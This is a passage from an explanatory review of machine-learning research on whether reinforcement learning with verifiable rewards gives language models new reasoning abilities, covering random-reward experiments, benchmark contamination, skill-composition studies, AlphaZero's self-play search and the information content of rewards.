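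Before training, the model used code on 325 of the 500 problems. After 150 steps with correct rewards, it used code on 237 and scored 78.2%. With rewards for wrong answers, it used code on 430 and scored 73.6%. The scores differ by less than five points even though code use moved in opposite directions, which is direct evidence that similar gains can come from different changes in the model.

Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping to explain how rewards assigned by coin toss can push a model in one direction, when upward and downward updates should cancel out. Once a token's probability has moved by more than 20% of its starting value, clipping stops updates that would push it further, but not updates that bring it back. A token that starts at 50% can pass the limit in either direction, so it gets corrections from both sides. A token that starts at 85% would reach the upper limit only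 at 102%, which is impossible, so it gets only the upward correction. On balance, training strengthens what the model already tends to write. When the researchers removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, although individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the clipping bias is too small to act as a learning signal, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. They argue that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right, because it gives few wrong responses that could be rewarded.

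### Memorized problems

The other main explanation is contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems were in the pretraining text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of them without seeing the full question. The rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any problems from a May 2025 benchmark, which came out after Qwen2.5. If Qwen memorized the MATH-500 problems, training with random rewards might only make it recite the answers more reliably. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this reading. It reports that such training makes the answers more predictable to a contaminated model and the questions less predictable.

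Contamination also weakens some comparisons of pass@k, because a base model might recall an answer once in several hundred attempts. When given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest for 4 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems but only 1 of the 272 Minerva problems. Memorization therefore probably doesn't explain the base model's lead on Minerva.

To rule out memorization, Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, until its average reward exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the base model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. However, the answers had long decimals that the model almost never matched exactly, so the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. This is a richer signal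 than the 1 or 0 that RLVR normally gives.

A study from October 2026 shows that contamination can't be the whole explanation. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained saved versions of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its training on text, using newly generated grade-school problems:

| Saved version | Accuracy before | Average gain, random rewards | Average gain, correct rewards |
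|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 4.3 points | 79.5 points |
| Start of mid-training | 13.5% | 26.8 points | – |

Mid-training is a later stage that uses more carefully selected text. The 26.8-point average gain comes mainly from four of eight runs, which reached 59% to 77.5%. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. Random rewards can therefore help on problems the model has never seen, but not dependably. The first row is better evidence about RLVR because correct rewards produced a large gain there and random rewards did not.

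Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs with random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The training prompts contained no problem to solve, so the successful runs must have strengthened a general way of responding. But picking the best run requires the correct answers, so a developer without them would not know which run to keep.

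Their results also suggest that starting accuracy doesn't fully explain the gains. When two versions of the model trained on identical responses with identical random rewards, the later version still gained more on average. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes the cause of these gains as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

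### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, kept the correct reward but trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single problem. They repeated this with many different problems. In one run, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score that training on 1,209 problems produced. Average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks was 35.7% after training on the single problem and 35.9% after training on the 1,209.

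Training on a problem can improve a model's benchmark accuracy even if the problem teaches it little mathematics. Another effective problem is about the wind pressure on a sail. Its last step is finding the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, and the base model already gave 12.7 in 58% of its attempts. The reference answer was 12.8, which is slightly wrong. Accuracy on the sail problem leveled off near 100% within 100 training steps, but benchmark accuracy kept improving for more than 1,000 further steps. By the end, the model's solutions to the sail problem mixed correct calculations with multilingual gibberish, while its solutions to other problems remained readable.

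Some of the gain from training on one problem came from better formatting, and Wang, Yang and colleagues say this is also true of training on the full set of 1,209. They also trained the model with only a bonus for higher entropy and no reward, which raised MATH-500 accuracy by 27.4 points, almost three quarters of the 37.6 points gained in the one-problem run that matched the full set. That match therefore shows mainly that the larger set added little on these tests, and a longer run on harder problems could still add more.

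The result has only partly held up on other models. Wang, Yang and colleagues report improvements for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but Shao and colleagues found that training on one problem often failed outside the Qwen family. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one specially designed problem can also improve reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and can outperform training on larger datasets.

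### Steering the base model

Steering shows how small a change can produce much of the gain, though it borrows from a trained model and so indirectly uses correct answers. Venhoff and colleagues built hybrids that recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning by adjusting the base model's activations at a small share of tokens. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trains a single vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations at one layer. At many layers, this recovers a substantial part of the gain from training the whole model. One fixed vector has little room to store new methods, so it more likely makes existing ones easier to trigger.

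But a base model can contain the representations a behavior depends on without showing the behavior. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a direction in a base model's activations that made the fine-tuned reasoning model backtrack when added to that model's activations. Adding the same direction to the base model did not make it backtrack, and neither did adding a direction taken from the reasoning model. Fine-tuning apparently taught the model to backtrack using a signal that the base model already computed but did not use in this way.

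Replacing tokens works better than power sampling. When *What RL Brings to Reasoning* inserted the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models disagreed, the base model recovered between 87% and all of the gain on MATH-500, across the same three model pairs. With 256 attempts per AIME problem, the 4-billion-parameter version of this hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is probably not due to chance, though its lead over the base model could be. The trained model's choices helped on problems it failed to solve alone, so its own pass@k understates what training added.

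### Imitating a stronger model

Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation trains the model on a teacher's complete solutions, which the model might never have written itself. In the earlier example with one logit per response, reinforcement learning changed the logits of rare responses slowly because the model seldom samples them. Distillation raises the logit of the teacher's response by the step size times one minus the response's probability. If that probability is one in a million, distillation raises the logit by almost the full step size, while reinforcement learning raises it on average by at most a millionth of the step size.

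Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two versions of it, one trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and one trained by reinforcement learning. The distilled model's pass@k stayed above the base model's at every k, while the reinforcement learning model lost its lead as k grew. Pass@k can therefore detect an expansion in what a model of this size can solve, so the lack of one after RLVR is not simply a flaw in the measurement. But the comparison includes only one distilled model, and its teacher was far larger and had itself been trained by reinforcement learning. The result shows that the small model could learn more than it did from RLVR, but it doesn't show where the teacher's strategies came from.

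*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) found that distillation reliably raised accuracy but expanded what a model could solve only when it introduced new knowledge. When the teacher's solutions taught only patterns of reasoning, the model improved on easier questions and got worse on the hardest ones, as it did with RLVR. Whether the training data contains something the model lacks may therefore matter more than whether the model learns by imitation or from rewards.

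Kim and colleagues also report that RLVR led their small models to produce good responses that they had not produced before training. A finite sample can't show that the base model was incapable of these responses, but the finding suggests that RLVR did more than reinforce the model's usual successes.

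## When does reinforcement learning produce abilities the starting model did not show?

Several research groups have used reinforcement learning to make a model reliable on problems it had never solved, even with a hundred or more attempts at each. They succeeded when something made the first rewards possible, such as easier problems that use the same skills, credit for partly correct answers, or a few relevant examples in earlier training. Without such help, the same algorithms usually left the model's success rate at or near zero.

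### Long training and many-step tasks

The best-known claim that reinforcement learning produces new abilities comes from ProRL, an unusually long training run that NVIDIA presented in May 2025. NVIDIA reported that the trained model almost always solved some puzzles on which the starting model always failed.

The main rival explanation is that such puzzles take many steps, so a gain in reliability at each step can look like a new ability. Wu and colleagues' graph-coloring test shows how large this effect can be. The base model solved 90% of the 20-vertex puzzles within 4,096 attempts, while the trained model solved 88% on the first attempt. If all the puzzles were equally hard, the base model would succeed about once in every 1,800 attempts. If the 20 choices in a coloring were independent, the base model would get each one right about 69% of the time, and the trained model about 99.4%.

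On Boxnet, a planning puzzle, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model after 16,384 attempts, which is better evidence of discovery. But a plan also takes many steps, so the base model may just need far more attempts.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) accept that ProRL extended what the model could do on some puzzles. But they note that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which make it hard to tell how a new strategy arose, so they designed a cleaner test.

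### From no success to 100%

Researchers turned Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots, into a small programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. Each robot carries a tape with a sequence of colors. A program can remove a color from the front, add one at the end, and choose the next instruction based on the front color. In one family of problems, called HAS, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

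The starting model was an instruction-tuned Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. In 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems, it never wrote a fully correct program. With 12,800 failures and no successes, we can be 95% confident that its average success rate was below about one in 4,300. Training it using GRPO with the usual reward, 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 otherwise, made no progress.

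The researchers then rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. Suppose eight programs pass 5, 5, 6, 5, 7, 5, 5 and 6 of ten tests. The all-or-nothing reward gives all eight zero, so there is no update. With partial credit, the mean reward is 0.55, so the program that passed seven tests has an advantage of +0.15 before any division by the standard deviation. The update favors whatever that program did differently.

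Partial credit stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct, probably because a program can pass most tests without tracking the whole sequence. Sun, Cao and colleagues then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole test set. The researchers call this jump "grokking", a term for sudden generalization after a long period without visible progress.

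Steady reinforcement of a rare strategy can produce a plateau followed by a jump, so the jump does not show that the model discovered a new strategy at that moment. In the earlier simplified policy with one logit per response, suppose there is one correct and one wrong response. Under the plain policy gradient, a small success rate then grows at a rate proportional to its square. A policy that starts at 0.01% and ends at 90% therefore spends about 99% of the training time below 1%.

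The partial-credit stage took the model from no measurable success to occasional success. Nobody showed the model a correct program, so the ability came from the reward, although this reward carried more information than the usual 1 or 0. However, the model may already have learned the method before this training. Sun, Cao and colleagues note that the puzzles resemble building finite-state automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, and detecting a sequence is a standard exercise for such machines. Training may have taught the model to express a familiar algorithm in an unfamiliar language. That would still be a large gain in what the model can solve, but it would not be a new elementary step.

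The recipe failed on a harder family called PREPEND, where partial credit rose slightly and then leveled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

### New combinations and new ideas

Sun, Cao and colleagues used a second task to test how far such abilities transfer. The model writes a program that simulates balls bouncing inside a polygon and reports their positions at a given time. Training covered six kinds of problem, each with one feature such as gravity or a rotating container. The starting model could already solve some of the easiest ones, so the all-or-nothing reward was enough for it to learn from. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200.

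The trained model then solved 50–75% of slightly harder problems, 15–50% of those at the next level, and under 10% of the hardest. It also solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features, such as a moving container with gravity, although the features had never appeared together in training and the starting model had solved almost none of these problems. The trained model still solved almost none of the problems with qualitatively different motion, such as a ball on a perfectly periodic path. An exact simulator should handle these paths too, so numerical errors may explain part of the failure.

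*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, found much weaker transfer in mathematics. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on sets of 1,000 generated problems. Training on easy problems often helped with somewhat harder ones of the same kind. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the trained difficulty and by 53 points one level up. But when the researchers trained the model on two skills separately and tested it on problems that combined them, accuracy usually rose by only a few points, even where the model had mastered both skills.

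In one case, training a model to find the greatest common divisor of two integers and the roots of polynomials did not improve its test results on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. For example, x^5 + x^3 − x^2 − 1 and x^4 − 3x^2 − 4 factor into (x^2 + 1)(x^3 − 1) and (x^2 + 1)(x^2 − 4), so their greatest common divisor is x^2 + 1. To solve such problems, the model has to extend a method for integers to polynomials.

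Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that this is why their combinations worked better. A program can include code for gravity next to code for a moving container, while *OMEGA* uses problems chosen because the model can't solve them by applying one skill after the other.

*OMEGA* also tested problems for which the practiced method fails. For example, the model learned to solve polynomial equations by testing possible rational roots, and then had to solve x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x − 4 = 0, which has no rational roots. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into t^5 − 32/t^5 = 4, which is quadratic in t^5. After training, accuracy on problems of this type was often 0%. The one clear gain, of 10 points, came from variants simple enough for the old method. On problems about the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell from 70% to about 40%, so practice with one method can make a model worse at finding another.

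This is good evidence that practicing one method does not produce a different one, but weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning can discover, because the model never received a reward on the problems that needed the new method. In the Manufactoria experiment, by contrast, the researchers trained and tested the model on the same kind of problem.

### Combining known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, directly rewarded a model for combining functions. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, gave them meaningless names such as func_16, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what each one does. The prompts included the definitions while the researchers collected correct solutions, but not during the later training, so the model had to remember each function from its name.

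As a made-up example, suppose func_16 puts an x after every vowel and func_2 reverses a string. To find func_2(func_16("code")), the model has to apply the inner function first, which gives "coxdex", and then reverse the result to get "xedxoc". If it applies the functions in the wrong order, it gets "exdoxc". If it skips one, it gets "coxdex" or "edoc". A model that always applies either function correctly when it appears alone can still make any of these mistakes.

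The researchers then ran GRPO on combinations of two functions. The model received a reward of 1 for the right final string and saw no worked solutions. They tested it on functions they had left out of this stage. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on combinations of three functions and from 1% to about 15% on combinations of four, although training never combined more than two. When they ran GRPO on single functions instead, accuracy reached about 90% on single functions but stayed below 25% on combinations of two and near zero on combinations of three or more.

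Greater reliability on each function can't explain this difference. If a model gets single functions right 90% of the time and can chain them without error, it should solve 81% of two-function problems and 73% of three-function ones. The model lacked a dependable way to connect the functions, and it learned one by practicing on pairs. After training, it ignored part of a combination much less often, and 55% of its remaining failures were mistakes about a single function.

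Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct solutions, reached only 15% accuracy on two functions and never more than 2.6% on three after training on the same two-function problems. Reinforcement learning reached 64% and 27%. Neither method used outside solutions, so the advantage must come from how reinforcement learning uses the rewards. One difference is that it also makes wrong responses less likely.

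The starting model already solved 5% of the three-function problems, often enough for ordinary sampling to find correct solutions easily, so training may have only sharpened an existing ability. But that average could come from a few easy combinations, and Yuan and colleagues report large gains in pass@k on hard combinations where the starting model almost always failed. They suspect that the base models in Yue and colleagues' study caught up with the trained models partly because the base models could already solve most of the test problems, which left little need to learn anything new during training.

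The new skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number, so it can't have come from memorizing string patterns. A model that knew the basic Countdown skills but had practiced combining skills only on strings solved 35% of Countdown problems with three levels of composition.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown itself and examined the structure of the models' solutions. The expression (8 − 2) × (5 + 1) is balanced because it joins two small calculations, while 9 − (2 × (5 − 3)) is deep and nests to the right because the right side of each operation contains the next one. The trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practiced on and used structures that had not appeared in training. They learned shallow, balanced structures before deep ones and stayed weak on expressions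 that nest to the right. One possible reason is that the model has to write the first number of such an expression before it has worked out the rest.

### What the starting model needs

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested which skills a model needs before reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. They invented biographies, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on some of the facts, and supplied others in the prompt. Some questions required both kinds of fact, such as one about the occupation of the business partner of a company's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to recall the partner and the partner's occupation from training.

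All the models then went through the same reinforcement learning on 12,800 mixed questions. A model that had first learned separately to answer from memory and to answer from the prompt nearly doubled its accuracy. Models with only one of these skills improved much less. So did models fine-tuned on a limited number of mixed questions, even though they started at about the same accuracy as the model with both skills. The model with both skills still outperformed its starting version when each had 512 attempts, but when fine-tuning had used mixed questions directly, the starting version caught up by 32 attempts.

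This supports the idea that reinforcement learning can build on separate skills, but the skills were less elementary than the name "atomic" suggests. The memory and prompt questions required chains of two to five facts, so the model could already chain facts. It could also sometimes combine the two sources, since it answered 24–35% of mixed questions before reinforcement learning began.

In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small transformers from scratch so that they knew everything the models had seen. The training data used two string operations. One replaces each character according to a fixed table, and the other moves the first character to the end. Replacement turns TSKE3 into 4EUOT, and a shift then gives EUOT4. When pretraining included double replacements and double shifts but no mixtures of the two operations, accuracy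 on mixtures was 0% both before and after GRPO. When mixtures made up 2.5% of the pretraining data, accuracy on them reached 75%, and GRPO raised it by up to 10 points.

GRPO makes no update when every rollout is wrong, so the result at 0% is expected. It is also weak evidence about large language models, which have seen many examples of doing one thing after another. Another test in the same study shows that a model can improve from a score of 0%. Models pretrained only on problems with two or three steps scored 0% on one-step problems, but GRPO on one-step problems raised their score by 6 points. A single step is part of the longer procedure, so these models presumably stopped after one step often enough to earn some rewards.

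Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found that a pretrained model, too, can fail to learn composition, which here means solving a chain of smaller problems where each answer feeds into the next. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and arithmetic modulo 11, with the numbers replaced by arbitrary symbols. If fine-tuning had included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the separate parts.

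The researchers say this is in tension with the string experiment. A likely reason for the difference is that Yuan and colleagues trained on the shortest possible combinations, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three or more. A model with no practice at chaining may almost never earn a reward on chains that long.

They also tested whether training would invent a missing method. Some problems gave a number and a list of operations and asked for the result, which is easiest to find by working forward. Others gave the result and asked for the original number, which is easiest to find by working backward and undoing each operation. The researchers fine-tuned models on forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture, using problems with two to five steps. The table shows accuracy on problems with six to nine steps, in percent:

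| Method in fine-tuning | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

The model that knew both methods had chosen between them at random, and training taught it a new rule for matching the method to the problem. The models that knew only one method improved only on the problems that suited it, and only if training included longer problems. On the unsuitable problems, they scored 11–12% before training and about the same afterward. A random guess among the 11 possible answers is right 9% of the time, so most of the rewards on these problems probably went to lucky guesses, and hardly any to the method the models lacked.

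These runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and used a KL penalty 50 times as strong as DeepSeek-R1's. Longer training with a weaker penalty might have produced a different result.

### A theory of when composition is learnable

Most of these results make sense if composition requires both reliable skills and a way to connect them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) develops a similar theory, in which a model has to learn routing, or how skills connect, in addition to the skills themselves. It then tests how fine-tuning on worked combinations and later reinforcement learning together help a model handle new combinations.

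If a is the chance of applying one skill correctly and c is the chance of connecting the skills correctly, the chance of solving a problem with n skills is c × a^n. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, practice with single functions raised a to about 0.9, but the model solved fewer than 25% of the two-function problems, so c was below 0.31. Practice with pairs raised accuracy on those problems to 64%. If a stayed the same, c rose to about 0.79 for two functions but was only 0.37 for three, where accuracy was 27%. The model learned to connect functions, but did so less reliably as the chains grew longer.

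The formula also explains why weak skills can prevent a model from learning to connect them. Suppose c is 1%. If a is 0.9, the model solves 0.8% of two-skill problems, and about 6% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success. If a is 0.3, fewer than 1% of groups do. If c is zero, practicing single skills never produces a reward on a combination.

When models can already connect skills easily, training on single skills can be enough. Wang and colleagues trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems, including one based on the Rubik's Cube, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. Success rates on these expressions correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients of 0.69 to 0.96. This suggests that the single steps were the main bottleneck, although a correlation does not prove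 that c was near 1. Pretrained models have seen many chains of arithmetic operations, so they probably already knew how to evaluate a longer expression.

Combining features in the bouncing-ball programs may have worked for the same reason, since ordinary code constantly joins separate parts.

When the difficult part is connecting skills, it is better to train on combinations of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that this also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills does less for combinations. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, also support the view that reinforcement learning discovers new strategies. They studied an artificial grammar of rewriting rules, where they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained.

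### Does the new ability come from the reward or from the guidance?

Many methods help a model reach its first successes by changing what it explores. The more of the solution a method supplies, the less of the new ability we can credit to the reward.

Instead of giving partial credit, Sun, Cao and colleagues tried a curriculum of easier problems, which contained no solutions. The model first practiced basic Manufactoria problems, then one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally the HAS problems. It mastered HAS almost completely after practicing problems about matching patterns of colors, but made little progress after practicing ones that treated the colors as binary digits and compared numbers. Both curricula trained the model through reward, but the successful one also reflected the researchers' knowledge of which skills HAS requires.

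Composed prompts work similarly. *Composition-RL* (2026) builds new training problems by combining existing ones whose answers a program can check. This can make problems that have become too easy useful for training again. If a model solves each of three problems 95% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight rollouts on any one of them are entirely correct and produce no update. If a composed problem requires all three answers and the model combines them without error, it succeeds 86% of the time, and only 29% of groups are entirely correct. Nobody gives the model a solution to the composed problem, so whatever it learns about combining answers comes from the reward.

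Most of an ability can come from supervised examples given before reinforcement learning. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with and without a supervised warm-up, on chains of four string functions. Without the warm-up, reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy, even with twice the token budget. The warm-up alone reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%. With a smaller set of functions that leave the string's length unchanged, accuracy rose from 48% after the warm-up to 61% after reinforcement learning. In both cases, the warm-up alone reached about four fifths of the final accuracy. However, reinforcement learning might have worked without the warm-up if it had started with pairs of functions, as Yuan and colleagues did, instead of chains of four.

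Another approach gives the model a prefix, the beginning of a solution written by a different model, and has it continue from there. Suppose a solution needs an idea that the model finds once in a million attempts, followed by work that it completes half the time. If the prefix contains the idea, half the rollouts earn a reward. But if the update applies only to the tokens the model wrote itself, it directly reinforces the later work and not the idea, which came from the other model. The model becomes more likely to find the idea unaided only if practice on the later work also changes how it begins solutions.

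A model can also learn more from its own attempts. When a problem came up again, Sun, Cao and colleagues added up to three of the model's earlier successful solutions to the new rollouts. The jump in success came earlier, but training then converged more slowly. When they also told the model which tests its program had failed and let it continue writing, the jump came even earlier, but training became less stable. Both methods use only the model's own attempts and the verifier's results, so the gain still comes from the reward and the checks it is based on.

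Longer reasoning can lead a model to discover new strategies without outside help. If an approach works 5% of the time and the model can recognize a correct result, 40 tries within one response succeed about 87% of the time. Mostly, this lets the model solve in one response what it could already solve given many separate samples. But it can also make successes on hard problems frequent enough for training to reward them. If a single try succeeds once in 10,000 times, only 0.08% of groups of eight single-try responses contain a success. With 40 tries in each response, about 3% do. The model can also use what went wrong in earlier tries to improve later ones, which it can't do across separate samples.

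The benefit depends on the model's ability to judge its own work. *OMEGA* examined four leading reasoning models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Even on the easiest problems, about 38% of the wrong responses had reached the correct answer and then abandoned it. Wrong responses were also consistently longer than correct ones. On matrix problems, the share of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning spent on calculation fell from about 65% at the lowest difficulty to under 40% at the highest, while the share spent guessing the answer rose. These models are now old, but the findings show why a larger budget alone may not lead to new solutions.

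### Where the positive and negative results agree

In these experiments, the model learns a missing ability only if training gives higher rewards to attempts that bring it closer to that ability. These differences in reward can come from rare successes, partial credit, or easier problems that use the same skills. Rewarding lucky guesses or a method the model already uses does not help, even if those rewards are frequent.

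The model also needs the component skills and must be able to combine them at least occasionally. It can learn to combine them from pretraining text, from fine-tuning, or from problems that combine only a few skills during reinforcement learning. The training problems must then require the new ability. A model that practices only single skills, or only problems as easy as those in fine-tuning, often still can't solve harder combinations.

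Under these conditions, reinforcement learning can make a model solve problems that its starting version practically never solved, and some of what it learns carries over to longer or different combinations. There is much weaker evidence that it can produce methods not built from familiar parts. *OMEGA* and the bouncing-ball experiment found almost no transfer to such methods, but neither rewarded the model on problems that required them. In the most direct test, a model was rewarded on problems that suited a method missing from its fine-tuning, and it showed no sign of that method.

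## How much do frontier models and game-playing systems owe to reinforcement learning?

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, owes nearly all of its ability to reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can discover strategies without human examples. Its contribution to frontier language models is harder to judge. These models take in far more information from text than from rewards, but a small amount of information can greatly change what a model can do. The mathematical results of late 2026 show that the training process as a whole can produce new knowledge, but they don't show which stage made this possible.

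### What AlphaZero had

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave a neural network with random parameters only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go, then had it play against itself. In chess, it overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. During training, it also independently discovered the 12 openings people play most often.

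Sampling the untrained network would never have revealed this ability. If a player has 30 legal moves each turn, 3 of them good, and needs 40 good moves in a row, random play would produce such a run once in 10^40 games. These strategies were far outside the starting network's empirical support, and the network can't have learned them by imitation, because it had no human games to learn from.

Yue and colleagues attributed the limits of RLVR to the enormous number of possible texts, but a large search space doesn't by itself rule out discovery. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible positions at about 10^47 for chess and 10^71 for shogi, and AlphaZero mastered both with one architecture. However, AlphaZero had advantages that standard RLVR lacks, most importantly tree search.

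For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. Before choosing a move, the program simulates many continuations, favoring moves that the network rates highly and moves it has rarely tried. The share of simulations that go to each move gives a new set of probabilities, usually better than the network's own. Training then minimizes

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

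plus a penalty on large parameters. Here z is the final result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move a, p(a) is the network's probability and π(a) is the search's. The second term makes the network imitate the search.

Suppose AlphaZero's network gives a strong move a probability of 2%, and a look-ahead search raises this to 60%. With one logit per move and a step size of 1, training raises the move's logit by 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58. With a reward of 1 or 0, the plain policy gradient would raise it by at most 0.02, because the network rarely picks the move. Search therefore lets AlphaZero learn a good move before it is common in its games, whereas RLVR can usually reinforce a rare step only when the policy samples it.

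In self-play, the opponent was always about as strong as the player, so neither side won nearly every game. Rewards were available from the start because even a random player sometimes beats another random player. A fixed set of mathematics problems doesn't adjust to the model's ability, and if the model never solves any of them, researchers have to supply easier problems or give partial credit.

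The set of moves was also small. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 900 ways to play the next two, compared with 10 billion ways to write the next two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. A language model can narrow its search to the few tokens to which it assigns high probability, but it then tends to miss the unlikely steps that discovery may require.

AlphaZero used search during matches too. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, or nearly five million in a one-minute turn, so its results reflect both the network and the search. But Stockfish examined almost 900 times as many positions and still lost, so what the network had learned clearly mattered.

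### AlphaProof and search in mathematics

AlphaProof, another system from Google DeepMind, combines a language model with search and reinforcement learning. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. A separate geometry system, which Google DeepMind (2024) presented alongside it, solved a fourth. According to Nature Asia (2025), their combined score was equivalent to a silver medal, though the researchers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

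Lean is similar to the step-by-step checker in the earlier example of a problem that needs 20 correct steps. It rejects an invalid step immediately, so the search can try another without restarting the proof. Lean doesn't check whether a valid step is useful, so AlphaProof has to learn that from which attempts end in a complete proof. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated and trained on many variants of the problem. This partly replaces self-play, because some variants are easier than the original and can produce the first rewards.

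AlphaProof is weaker evidence of discovery than AlphaZero, because its language model had already learned from human text. But it suggests that RLVR's difficulties come partly from its usual design, in which the model writes a complete response and gets one reward at the end.

### How much information is in a reward?

Some AI safety researchers argue that language models still owe most of their ability to imitation, meaning pretraining and fine-tuning on examples. They accept that RLVR is useful but claim that it makes a small change to a model that has already learned most of what it needs. Part of their argument compares how much information each kind of training provides.

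A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit per rollout. If the success rate is p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is largest at a success rate of 50%, when the result is hardest to predict. When the model almost always fails, another failure provides almost no information:

| Success rate | Average bits per rollout | Rollouts per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 |
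| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 680 |
| One in a million | 0.00002 | 47,000 |

Pretraining provides information at every token. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that each token provides up to 16 bits at first and about 3 bits for most of the run, once the model can predict text well. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning rollout of 10,000 tokens provides at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token, and a rollout on a long software task might take a million tokens. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining for the same amount of computation.

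DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts could have provided at most one bit each, or 5.3 million bits in total, which would fit in a file of about 660 kilobytes. A pretraining run of 10 trillion tokens at 3 bits each provides 30 trillion bits, almost six million times as much. These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord cautions that the actual amounts may be much lower. Partial credit can raise the limit for reinforcement learning.

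The comparison helps explain why AlphaZero could start from random play. The final result of each game carried little information, but the search used extra computation to produce a detailed training target for every position. In the example where search raised a move from 2% to 60% and the other moves kept their relative proportions, the search's probabilities diverge from the network's by about 2.4 bits for a single position, and a game has dozens of positions.

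### Why a few bits can matter

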